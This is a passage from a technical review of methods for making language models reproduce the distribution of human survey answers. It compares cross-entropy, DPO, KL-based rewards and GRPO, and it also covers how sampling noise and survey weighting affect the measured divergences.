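Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by how often two independent answers match. They divide the model's match rate by the human one to get a collision ratio, which is 1 when the model's answers are as varied as the population's, above 1 when they are too alike and below 1 when they are too varied.

They fine-tuned two Gemma models from Google and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all with four billion parameters or fewer. The data covered 473 questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and part of the World Values Survey. Each training example is one respondent's answer, and the prompt describes the respondent's demographic group, such as their age, sex, region and education. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

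With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median collision ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Training on fewer could push the ratio away from 1. One Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey started at 0.99, rose to 2.22 early on and then returned to near 1. Training on all the data reduced the median total variation distance from 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and survey, to 0.06–0.11.

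Forward KL's limit on the gap in matching probability, described earlier, is loose here. After full training, the median forward KL was between 0.012 and 0.045. The square roots of these values allow gaps of 0.11 to 0.21, but the median observed gaps were only 0.02 to 0.03.

To explain why limited data can push variety in either direction, they split the average gap over repeated training runs into three terms:

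Σ Var(q(i)) + Σ b(i)² + 2 Σ p(i) b(i)

Here b(i) is the model's average error on answer i. The first two terms are never negative, so they can only make the model's answers more alike. The third is negative when the model underproduces common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. If a model always splits its answers evenly on our question, the terms are 0, 0.10 and −0.20. Two of the model's answers then match 25% of the time, compared with 35% for two people's answers.

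Skobelev and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning corrects both too little variety and too much. Their surveys support only the first claim, because none of the four models started out clearly too varied. The evidence for the second comes from a test with computer programs, in which two Qwen models moved from ratios of 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00 after training. That test excluded programs with syntax errors, which were most of what both models wrote at first.

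### A study that finds the opposite

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) argues that both general post-training and fine-tuning on surveys erase variation. The study uses World Values Survey data from 12 countries, with 15 questions for training and six others for testing. Each prompt describes one respondent in about 60 words, including their age, religion, trust in strangers and whether their values are traditional or secular, and the model predicts a single answer. For each country and question, Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, then averages these spread ratios, which would ideally be 1.

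Some of the models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred answer is the respondent's own, and the rejected answer is one another respondent gave to the same question. The Wasserstein distances in the table are not divided by the length of the scale.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance |
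|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| The same, after DPO on survey data | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| After supervised survey training | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| After DPO on survey data | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
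| After a reward for the exact answer | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| After a reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Tulu 3 is a family of models made by further training Llama 3.1. The first stage of that training, general instruction tuning, removed about half the spread. Survey training with DPO then removed more, although it brought the overall distribution closer to the human one. Supervised survey training, which Skobelev and colleagues used, reduced the spread only slightly.

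The survey-trained Tulu model kept 70 to 87% of the human spread in five Western countries, but only 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. The Qwen models showed little or no such gap, so survey training does not inevitably cause it. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the Tulu model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, while the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). That answer is good for an assistant giving its own view, but it would badly mislead a researcher studying attitudes to domestic violence.

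### Why the two studies differ

Skobelev and colleagues record the model's probabilities for all the answers, while Ziaei mostly records only its most probable answer. Suppose 100 respondents share a description, and 50% of them choose answer A, 27% B, 15% C and 8% D. A model that reproduces these shares exactly has a collision ratio of 1. If the same model always gives its most probable answer, it answers A all 100 times and has a spread ratio of 0.

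This can't explain all of the lost spread. When Ziaei sampled answers at a temperature of 1, the spread ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 for the survey-trained Tulu model and from 0.62 to 0.65 for the Qwen model trained with DPO. DPO had evidently concentrated both models' probabilities. The Qwen model that had supervised training wasn't tested this way, so its ratio of 0.68 doesn't show that cross-entropy has the same effect. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the full distribution of answers for each description. Ziaei argues that it leads a model towards the average answer, but squared error is the loss that does this.

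The studies also differ in their conditioning and test questions. Skobelev and colleagues give the model a description of a demographic group and test it on the same questions it trained on, after training on up to 4.7 million answers. Their tests with new respondents also reuse the training questions. Ziaei gives the model a description of an individual's values and tests it on new questions after training on at most 100,000 answers, which is much harder.

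The two measures could disagree even on identical data, because the collision ratio can be the same for a divided public as for a moderate one. If a model splits its answers evenly between the two middle points of a four-point scale, two answers drawn at random match half the time. The same is true if it splits them evenly between the two ends, but the standard deviation is then three times as large.

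Skobelev and colleagues report medians over thousands of combinations of question and demographic group, so a minority of groups could still lose much of their variety. Ziaei pools respondents by country, which reveals cases like Nigeria, but uses only six questions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Cross-entropy training can restore a population's variety of opinion when there are enough answers to the questions that matter. This may not carry over to new questions or to DPO.

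### Preferences and rewards favour the majority

DPO has a built-in tendency to exaggerate majorities. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and the starting model π_ref already matches them. In 60% of the training pairs, yes is the preferred answer. The DPO loss is then lowest when

q(yes)/q(no) = π_ref(yes)/π_ref(no) × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With β at 0.05, the value Ziaei used, the exponent is 20 and the ratio of yes to no grows from 1.5 to about 5,000. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves in this direction.

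Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, turned questions from GlobalOpinionQA into short dialogues and built preference pairs that followed the answer shares in one country at a time. They tracked the reward margin, which measures how far training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one. Under DPO, the margin grew for the most common opinions but was negative and kept falling for the least common.

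Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model choose an opinion first and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the model to match its opinion probabilities to the survey shares. The other applies DPO to the response, given the chosen opinion, so a response that rejects a policy no longer competes with one that supports it. The table shows average Jensen-Shannon distances between the model's opinions and the survey.

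| Model and country | Supervised training | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia 2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia 2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In Yao and colleagues' study, DPO made the match worse in every case, whereas in Ziaei's it improved the Wasserstein distance. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues applied DPO to models that supervised training had already brought close to the survey, so exaggerating the majority view moved them away from it. Ziaei applied it to models that had not yet learned from any survey.

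When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of GDPO separately, only the part that matches opinion shares reduced the distance substantially. This suggests that the improvement comes from fitting the distribution directly, not from handling preferences better. The distances measure only the opinion the model chooses, not the text it then writes. GPT-4o classified only 47 to 63% of GDPO responses as containing the chosen opinion, so the opinions readers see may be much further from the survey.

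A reward based on survey shares can fail in the same way as DPO. In the last row of Ziaei's results, the reward for each answer was its share among people in that country divided by the share of the most common answer. On our question, the rewards would be 1 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.16 for D. A model that matched the survey would average 0.70, while one that always answered A would average 1. As with any fixed reward, a model can get the highest score by always giving the same answer, here the most common one. A reward that trains a model to match the shares has to depend on how often the model already gives each answer.

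### Comparisons that are still missing

The direct comparisons between divergences on opinion polls described so far all involve KL and Wasserstein. KL did better in both the test by Suh and colleagues and the earlier results from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, but not by enough to establish that it is better for every model or survey.

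Suh et al., Jo, Skobelev et al., Ziaei, and Yao et al. do not compare forward with reverse KL, or train with total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suh et al. chose forward KL for the theoretical reason that it penalises a model for underproducing common answers. GDPO's KL term puts the model first, which would make it reverse KL, but its formula also has a likelihood term that acts like forward KL, so GDPO's success isn't evidence for either direction.

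A useful test would train the same model on the same survey shares with each direction of KL, stopping at several points during training. Based on the slopes calculated earlier, the two directions should differ most after brief training, on answers that the starting model almost never gives. Researchers would need to report those answers separately, because the average distance can be small even when they have disappeared.

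## How far can a divergence be trusted with few respondents and few generations?

Survey shares are estimated from a limited number of respondents, and a model's answer shares from a limited number of generations. Putting these estimated shares straight into a divergence's formula gives a plug-in estimate, which is above zero on average even when the model and the population agree perfectly. For small groups, this excess can be as large as the mismatches researchers want to measure.

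### Why a perfect model scores above zero

Suppose the true shares on our invented question about a religious minority are 50, 27, 15 and 8%, and a model reproduces them exactly. A pollster asks 100 people, and 47 choose A, 30 choose B, 16 choose C and 7 choose D. The total variation distance between the model and this survey is 0.04, even though the model matches the true shares. Another sample would be off in other directions, but a distance can't be negative, so averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these errors.

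For KL, the size of the excess follows from the approximation given earlier, half the sum of the squared errors divided by p(i). In a random sample of n people, the expected squared error of share i is p(i)(1 − p(i))/n. Dividing by p(i), summing over the k options and halving gives

expected forward KL ≈ (k − 1)/(2n)

The shares cancel, so only the number of options and the number of respondents matter. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) gives a large-sample limiting distribution with this mean. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) proves a bound for samples of any size, which implies an average of at most (k − 1)/n, twice the large-sample mean.

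For total variation, the average absolute error of a share is about 0.8 times its standard error, so

expected total variation ≈ 0.4 × Σ √(p(i)(1 − p(i))/n)

On our question this is 0.63/√n. The same reasoning works for the Wasserstein distance if we use cumulative shares.

| Respondents | Forward KL | Total variation | Wasserstein divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
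| 10,000 | 0.00015 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Increasing the number of respondents tenfold reduces KL by a factor of ten, but the other two only by a factor of about three. If the shares are unknown, a developer can use a bound on expected total variation cited in *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025). The bound is √(k/n)/2, where k is the number of answer options and n is the number of respondents. For four options and 100 respondents, it is 0.1.

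These figures are averages, and individual questions vary around them. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy* (2021) notes that rescaled KL follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. With 100 respondents, even a perfect model would therefore have a forward KL above 0.039 on about 1 in 20 four-option questions.

Free-text answers are harder to measure because many of them are rare. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives a bound on total variation in which any answer rarer than 1/n contributes its whole share. If 50 opinions each have a share of 0.5%, a sample of 100 people will miss about 30 of them, and the 50 together will add 0.15 to a perfect model's expected total variation from the sample.

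### Correcting for the noise

Forward KL is easy to correct. If p̂ is the observed share, forward KL equals Σ p̂(i) log p̂(i) minus Σ p̂(i) log q(i). The second sum is right on average because it is a plain average over respondents. All the excess comes from the first sum, and this excess is about (k − 1)/(2n) however far the model is from the population. A developer can subtract this amount to get a result that is nearly right on average, though it may be negative on a single question. Comparing two models on the same survey requires no correction, since the first sum is the same for both.

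Total variation has no such simple correction. The earlier model that gives C and D each six percentage points too rarely has a true distance of 0.12. Measured against samples of 100 people, its distance averages about 0.125, only 0.005 too high. The excess is small because most of the model's errors are larger than the sampling noise, so the noise raises them nearly as often as it lowers them. Subtracting the perfect model's average of 0.063 would leave about half the true distance.

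### Zero counts and smoothing

The chance that none of 100 respondents chooses D is only about 1 in 4,200, but reverse KL is infinite when that happens, so its expected value is infinite too. Forward KL has the same problem when the model's answers are sampled. It is infinite if D never appears in the sample, and a model that gives D exactly 8% of the time has an 8% chance of never giving it in 30 generations.

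The next table shows how smoothing, which adds a small number to every count, affects a sample of 20 people, none of whom chose D.

| Added to each count | Estimated share of D | D's term in reverse KL, if the model gives D 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.05 |

The score depends heavily on a number the developer chose, so papers that report a smoothed KL should state that number. Smoothing is also a Bayesian prior, because adding 1 to each of four counts has the same effect as adding four imaginary respondents who each choose a different answer. If view D is a prejudice that nobody in the population holds, smoothing still gives it 4.2% of the target, and the model will learn to voice it that often.

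The national average is a more realistic prior for a small group. Suppose 40 people from a group answer our question, and ten choose C and one chooses D. We could add 40 imaginary respondents whose answers match the national shares.

| | Group's own answers | National share | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: equal rights, programmes end | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| D: no equal rights | 2.5% | 8% | 5.25% |

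This shrinkage usually reduces the average error over many groups if the number of imaginary respondents reflects how much groups differ. But it pulls each group's estimate towards the majority. Here it halves the difference between the group and the majority on lawful dissent, and doubles the group's measured prejudice. Developers who shrink their targets should check the original counts before concluding that a group's views are ordinary.

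### Who answers, and what they admit

With survey weights, an answer's share is the total weight of the people who chose it divided by the total weight of all respondents. Suppose a sample has 800 people over 50, each with a weight of 0.5, and 200 younger people, each with a weight of 3. If 11% of the older people and 6% of the younger ones choose D, the unweighted share is 10% and the weighted share is 8%.

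Weights make the estimate noisier because a few people count for a lot. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is a respondent's weight. In this example it is 500, not 1,000, and a perfect model's expected total variation rises from 0.020 to 0.028. The formulas above should therefore use n_eff in place of n. Suh and colleagues weight their survey shares, while Skobelev and colleagues compare their models with unweighted answers, which describe the people who took part and not necessarily the public.

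Weights correct for characteristics that the pollster knows, such as age, but not for opinions that make people less likely to take part. Suppose 10% of the public would deny the minority equal rights, and 40% of those people agree to be interviewed, compared with 50% of everyone else. They will then make up about 8% of the survey, and interviewing more people won't change that.

Some people also hide views that they expect others to condemn. If 12% hold view D but a third of them choose C instead, the survey again records 8% for D, and it records 15% for C when the true figure is 11%. A model trained on these answers will understate the prejudice and overstate the lawful view. Careless respondents cause the opposite error. If 2% of people pick one of four answers at random, the survey will record about 1.5% for a view that 1% of people hold.

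Researchers can get around some of this reluctance with a list experiment. They ask half the respondents how many of several harmless statements they agree with, and ask the other half about the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who hold the sensitive view, without anyone having to admit to it. But the estimate is very noisy. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for asking them directly about a view that 8% of people hold. So a designer who wants the model to voice a prejudice at, say, half its true rate may not know the true rate to within a factor of two.

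### The human noise floor

Suh and colleagues estimated the sampling noise mentioned earlier by resampling their respondents 1,000 times. Each time, they drew respondents with replacement, keeping each person's weight and answers to all the questions. A resample should differ from the original sample about as much as the original differs from the population. The table compares the resulting average Wasserstein distances with those of their four trained models.

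| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Trained models | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.096 to 0.121 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |

This floor is a better benchmark than zero, because even a model that matched the population's opinions perfectly would score about 0.03 on our question with roughly 100 respondents. A score well below the floor on the training questions would mean that the model had overfitted to the random variation in one sample.

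Noise can also make the smallest group look like the worst-matched one, which matters for losses that concentrate on that group. After training, Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.159 for Muslims and 0.097 for white Americans, but the floors were 0.089 and 0.012. The distance was therefore less than twice the floor for Muslims and about eight times the floor for white Americans. Muslims made up only 0.7% of respondents in one of the surveys.

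Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that finer demographic categories describe people more specifically but leave fewer respondents in each category, which can make the reference shares unstable. Their study divides each of three countries into 21 groups by sex, age and education. Splitting a survey of 1,200 people evenly into 21 groups would leave about 57 people in each, and a perfect model's expected total variation on our question would then be 0.083.

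How far a published floor can be trusted depends partly on how it was estimated. Resampling can't produce an answer that nobody in the original sample gave, so it probably understates the noise in very small groups. Some researchers instead split the respondents into two halves and compare them. Each half is smaller than the full sample and both contain noise, so the distance between them is about twice the distance between the full sample and the population.

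### How many answers to generate

Counted answers have sampling noise, unlike letter probabilities. If the answers of n people and m generations come from the same distribution, the expected total variation between the two samples on our question is about 0.63 × √(1/n + 1/m). With 1,000 respondents and 30 generations it is 0.116, and increasing the respondents to 10,000 would only lower it to 0.115. With 1,000 of each it is 0.028.

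Measuring the share of a rare answer takes many more generations than people often use. The next table calculates the number needed with the standard formula, 1.96² × s(1 − s)/h², where s is the answer's share and h is the 95% margin of error.

| Share of answers | Margin of error | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 710 |
| 8% | 1 point | 2,830 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,520 |
| 1% | 0.25 points | 6,080 |

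When the count is zero, the standard interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never gives the answer. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes an interval based on KL that is valid for any sample size. If D never appears in 100 generations, this interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. So 100 generations can't distinguish a model that never denies equal rights from one that does so 3% of the time, and they can't show that a model stays within a 1% cap.

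Pooling questions reduces the number of generations needed for each. Twenty generations per question are too few to measure the share of prejudiced answers on any one question, but across 100 questions they estimate an average share of 8% with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

### How many people a model is worth

Generating more answers gives a more precise estimate of a model's own distribution, but doesn't bring that distribution closer to the public's. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes 60% of the time when 40% of people would. With few generations, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true value of 40%, but from about 18 generations onwards it is too narrow to include it.

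They use this to measure a model's quality by estimating how many real people it is worth, as if each of its answers came from one member of a fixed panel. Using questions with known human answers, they find the largest number of generations at which the model's intervals still cover the human result often enough. They then divide that number by 2, the factor by which they had inflated the intervals' variance. On OpinionQA, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of eight models. On school mathematics questions, all eight were worth around 20 or fewer.

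The figure of 58 is probably too high. The experiments use very conservative intervals, which at this sample size extend at least 0.36 either side of the estimate on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary interval from 58 real respondents would typically extend about 0.15 either side. Wider intervals still cover the human result at larger sample sizes, which raises the estimated number of people.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) made a simpler comparison using six models and the World Values Survey. One randomly chosen person was closer to the population average than the synthetic data in 47.5% of cases. This rose to 60.8% for two people, over 86% for 16 and 97.6% for 128. These results suggest a value much lower than 58, though the models, questions and criteria were different.

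Newer models don't seem to have removed the gap. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 language models on how well they reproduced survey data, including the distributions of answers and the correlations between them. The best language model scored 0.81, and a statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89, so even a perfect simulation could not be expected to reach 1. According to the paper, language models are adequate for checking the likely direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not for replacing a human sample.

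Describing a model's accuracy as equivalent to a single number of respondents can also hide poor performance on rare views. Huang and colleagues' figure for OpinionQA concerns the average position on a scale, which a model can get right while omitting an extreme answer. We can instead calculate how many respondents would give an equally accurate estimate of each answer's share. If the true share is p and the model's error is b, the number is p(1 − p)/b². A model that gives A 56% of the time instead of 50% is as accurate on that answer as a sample of 69 people. If it gives D 2% of the time instead of 8%, the error is also six points, but the equivalent sample is only 20 people.

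## What goes wrong when a model learns from its own sampled answers?

When a model reasons in writing or answers in its own words, developers can't get the probability of an opinion from the option letters. They have to sample answers, count them, and use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that the model gives too rarely. If they count only a few answers at a time, this procedure tends to make minority views rarer. A common training method can eliminate them, even with a reward meant to preserve them.

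### Why developers have to count answers

Suppose a model writes a paragraph of reasoning about our invented question on a religious minority and then chooses C, the lawful view that the programmes should end. The probability of C is the total probability of all possible texts that end in C. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) points out that there are far too many of these texts to add up their probabilities, so nobody can optimise the answer's probability directly. The same problem arises when thousands of wordings express one opinion. Surveys record people's choices but not their reasoning, so there is usually no human reasoning for the model to copy.

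Sampling avoids the sum. If π(y) is the probability of a complete text y, then

slope of q(i) = average over sampled texts of [1 if y gives answer i, otherwise 0] × slope of log π(y)

A developer can therefore lower any divergence D(p, q) by sampling texts and rewarding each one according to its answer:

R(i) = −∂D/∂q(i) + a constant

The constant has no effect on the average update because the probabilities of the answers always sum to one.

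*MaD-RL*, a September 2026 paper from Meta, derives this reward for four losses and chooses the constant so that every reward is zero when the model matches the target. Squared error, ½ Σ (q(i) − p(i))², has the derivative q(i) − p(i), so its reward is p(i) − q(i). The derivative is −p(i)/q(i) for forward KL, log(q(i)/p(i)) + 1 for reverse KL, and ½ log(q(i)/m(i)) for Jensen-Shannon, where m is the midpoint of p and q. The table shows the rewards for the earlier model, which gives the four answers 56%, 33%, 9% and 2% of the time.

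| Loss | Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p − q | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Forward KL | p/q − 1 | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| Reverse KL | log p − log q | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½(log m − log q) | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

These rewards change as the model's answers change, unlike the fixed popularity reward described earlier, which leads to the most common answer. Forward KL gives a large reward of 3.00 to D, the denial of equal rights, but the model chooses D only 2% of the time. The average push toward D is therefore 0.02 × 3.00 = 0.06, the same as for C. Under squared error, the average push is 0.0012 for D and 0.0054 for C, so D, the rarer answer, recovers more slowly.

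### Experiments with languages and common knowledge

The developer doesn't know q, so they have to use each answer's share of a group of samples instead. *MaD-RL* does this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers that score above the average become more probable.

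The experiments used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and five categories. One target gave each category 20%, and the other, called "peaked", gave three categories a third each and the other two nothing. In the simplest task, the model had to name one of five correct answers, such as one of the five oceans. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) from the target on new topics.

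| Reward | Even target, options listed | Peaked target, options listed | Even target, not listed | Peaked target, not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.429 |
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.311 |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.414 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.072 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.414 |

Forward KL fitted best in every column but produced more invalid answers. With the peaked target and no list of options, 24% of its answers fell outside the five valid ones, compared with about 10% for Jensen-Shannon and 11% for squared error.

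In the other tasks, the model solved mathematics problems in five human languages or wrote programs in five programming languages, and also earned a reward for being correct. All four losses came close to the even target in mathematics. On the peaked target, reverse KL had the lowest median divergence in all three data sets (0.006 to 0.007) and squared error the highest (0.022 and 0.029 in mathematics, 0.095 in programming). Squared error probably does badly because its penalty shrinks as an unwanted answer becomes rare. If the target probability p is zero and the model's probability q is 1%, p − q is only −0.01, while p/q − 1 is still −1.

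These results suggest that KL and Jensen-Shannon rewards fit uneven targets better than squared error does, but they are not decisive. Changing the weight on correctness affected the fit about as much as changing the loss. The experiments also concerned languages and common-knowledge choices rather than opinions, and neither target resembles a survey in which four answers all have different shares.

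### Answers missing from the sample

A model can't receive a reward for an answer it didn't sample. The next table shows how often an answer is missing from a group of samples, for different group sizes.

| How often the model gives the answer | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 27% | 7% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 8% | 51% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

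Even a model that gives D exactly 8% of the time will produce no D in about half of all groups of eight answers. If D's share falls to 1%, fewer than one group in twelve will contain it. If all eight answers are the same, they all get the same distribution reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero, so this reward can't bring the missing views back.

*MaD-RL* reports that some runs reduced a requested category to less than 2% of answers. Its starting model wrote almost all its solutions in English or Python, so the researchers first had to fine-tune it on examples in all five languages. A developer would probably need a similar first stage for opinions. If a model puts 99% of its probability on one option, 92% of its groups of eight sampled answers will contain only that option. Cross-entropy on the option letters avoids this problem because its slope depends on each option's survey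 share, even if the model never samples that option.

Small groups also make rare answers look too common when they do appear. One D in a group of eight counts as 12.5%, above its 8% target. We can show the effect by calculating the average reward for each answer when the model matches the survey exactly. Each average should be zero.

| Reward from a group of eight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
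| Squared error | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.106 | −0.115 |
| Forward KL | −0.004 | −0.081 | −0.272 | −0.513 |
| Reverse KL | −0.068 | −0.197 | −0.428 | −0.799 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.010 | −0.034 | −0.082 | −0.152 |

For forward KL, the error equals the probability that the answer is missing from the group. In every row, the penalty is largest for D and second largest for C, so training pushes a perfectly matched model towards the majority.

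### Leaving an answer out of its own count

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, correct this for squared error. They reward each answer by

2 × (p(i) − the share of the other answers in the group that are also i)

If a group of eight contains one D, none of the other seven answers is D, so that D gets a reward of 2 × (0.08 − 0), or 0.16. If the group contains two, each D gets 2 × (0.08 − 1/7), or −0.13. These rewards average to zero when the model matches the survey. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the group average, the expected update exactly follows the slope of squared error.

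They also tested a reward based on total variation, which keeps only the sign of the difference between p and the counted share. It worked about as well for common outcomes but failed for rare ones. In a group of eight, this reward treats any answer with a target share below 1/7 as too rare if none of the other seven answers matches it, and as too common otherwise. A prejudice that 1% of people hold would therefore earn a positive reward on average until the model expressed it about 9% of the time.

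In their main experiments, a small Qwen model had to draw from a distribution described in the prompt. Some prompts stated how a country had answered a GlobalOpinionQA question. With groups of 64, training removed 80 to 92% of the error beyond sampling noise on new prompts about opinions and coloured balls. Training still removed 56 to 69% when the prompts left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country.

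This approach may also do less damage to a model's other abilities than supervised training. On artificial distributions such as biased coins, supervised training with cross-entropy fitted the targets better, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 10 percentage points and scores on an instruction-following test by 23. The new reward changed these scores by only 0.1 and 1.6 points, though training on opinions and coloured balls lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

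### How subtracting the average favours the majority

Subtracting the group average normally makes training less noisy without changing what the model learns. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that this is no longer true when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. They study the reward

2p(i) − the share of the other answers in the group that are also i

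If GRPO samples only two answers at a time, this reward eventually trains the model to always answer A, even though the reward's average over the group is highest when q equals p, as matching a survey requires. If the two answers are A and D, A gets 1.00 and D gets 0.16, so training makes A more probable and D less probable. If both are A, they get the same reward and nothing changes. Whenever the rewards differ, the more popular answer gets the higher one and becomes more probable.

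With larger groups, each additional A still lowers the reward of the other A's. A correct update would count that loss against the new A. GRPO counts it in the new A's favour, because the loss also reduces the average reward that GRPO subtracts. Gao and colleagues show that the expected update is an answer's own reward plus α times its effect on the rewards of the rest of the group. The correct α is 1, but GRPO's is −1/(K − 1) for a group of K.

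For their reward, training settles where 2p(i) − (1 + α)q(i) is the same for every answer that survives. Under GRPO, this means that q is the projection of

2p × (K − 1)/(K − 2)

onto valid distributions. To compute the projection, we subtract the same number from every entry and replace negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the entries sum to one. With K = 8, our survey shares become 1.167, 0.630, 0.350 and 0.187. Subtracting 0.398 leaves about (0.77, 0.23, 0, 0), so both the lawful dissent and the prejudice disappear.

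The next table gives the result for other methods and group sizes. The row for the plain p − q reward comes from applying Gao and colleagues' theorem to the squared-error reward in *MaD-RL*, without rescaling by the group's standard deviation.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| Gao reward, GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gao reward, GRPO, K = 4 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
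| Gao reward, GRPO, K = 8 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gao reward, no average subtracted | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| Plain p − q, GRPO, K = 8 | 58.3% | 27.7% | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Arabi reward, GRPO, K = 4 | 62.3% | 27.8% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Arabi reward, GRPO, K = 8 | 54.2% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Arabi reward, GRPO, K = 64 | 50.4% | 27.0% | 14.8% | 7.7% |

Enlarging the group does not fix GRPO with the Gao reward, because the result only approaches the one in the row with no average subtracted. The error in Arabi and colleagues' version is roughly inversely proportional to group size, and it is negligible at the size they used. The targets in *MaD-RL* could not have revealed this distortion under squared error, because their non-zero shares were all equal and the projection keeps them equal.

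Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. A developer can get the same expected update from GRPO by multiplying the penalty for repeated answers by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the number of answers in the group. The multiplier is 7/3 for a group of eight, but no multiplier works for a group of two.

They tested these predictions by training a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on GlobalOpinionQA. The model answered as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the test covered 510 questions it had not seen in training. Before training, the sum of squared differences from the survey shares was 0.20.

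| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| No average subtracted | 0.13 | not run | not run |
| Arabi reward with GRPO | same as GRPO | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two samples, ordinary GRPO left the model much further from public opinion than it had been at the start. On 97% of the test items, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as many versions of GRPO do, gave a similar error of 0.51.

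This is strong evidence for the theory, since Gao and colleagues made the predictions before running the experiments. It isn't evidence that reinforcement learning beats supervised training, because they didn't include cross-entropy in the comparison. They could have done so, since the model answered with a single letter.

### Why KL rewards are harder to correct

Leaving an answer out of its own count doesn't work directly for KL. If D appears only once, its share among the other answers is zero, so both p/q and log p − log q become infinite.

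*Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026) explains why no correction can remove all the bias from estimates of logarithmic rewards. The average of any score computed from K sampled answers is a polynomial in the true share, and a logarithm is not a polynomial. The reward for squared error is a polynomial, so a developer can estimate it without bias.

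They study rewards equal to the logarithm of a target share that the developer also estimates from the samples. For an answer with share s, the average reward is too low by about

(1 − s)/(2Ks)

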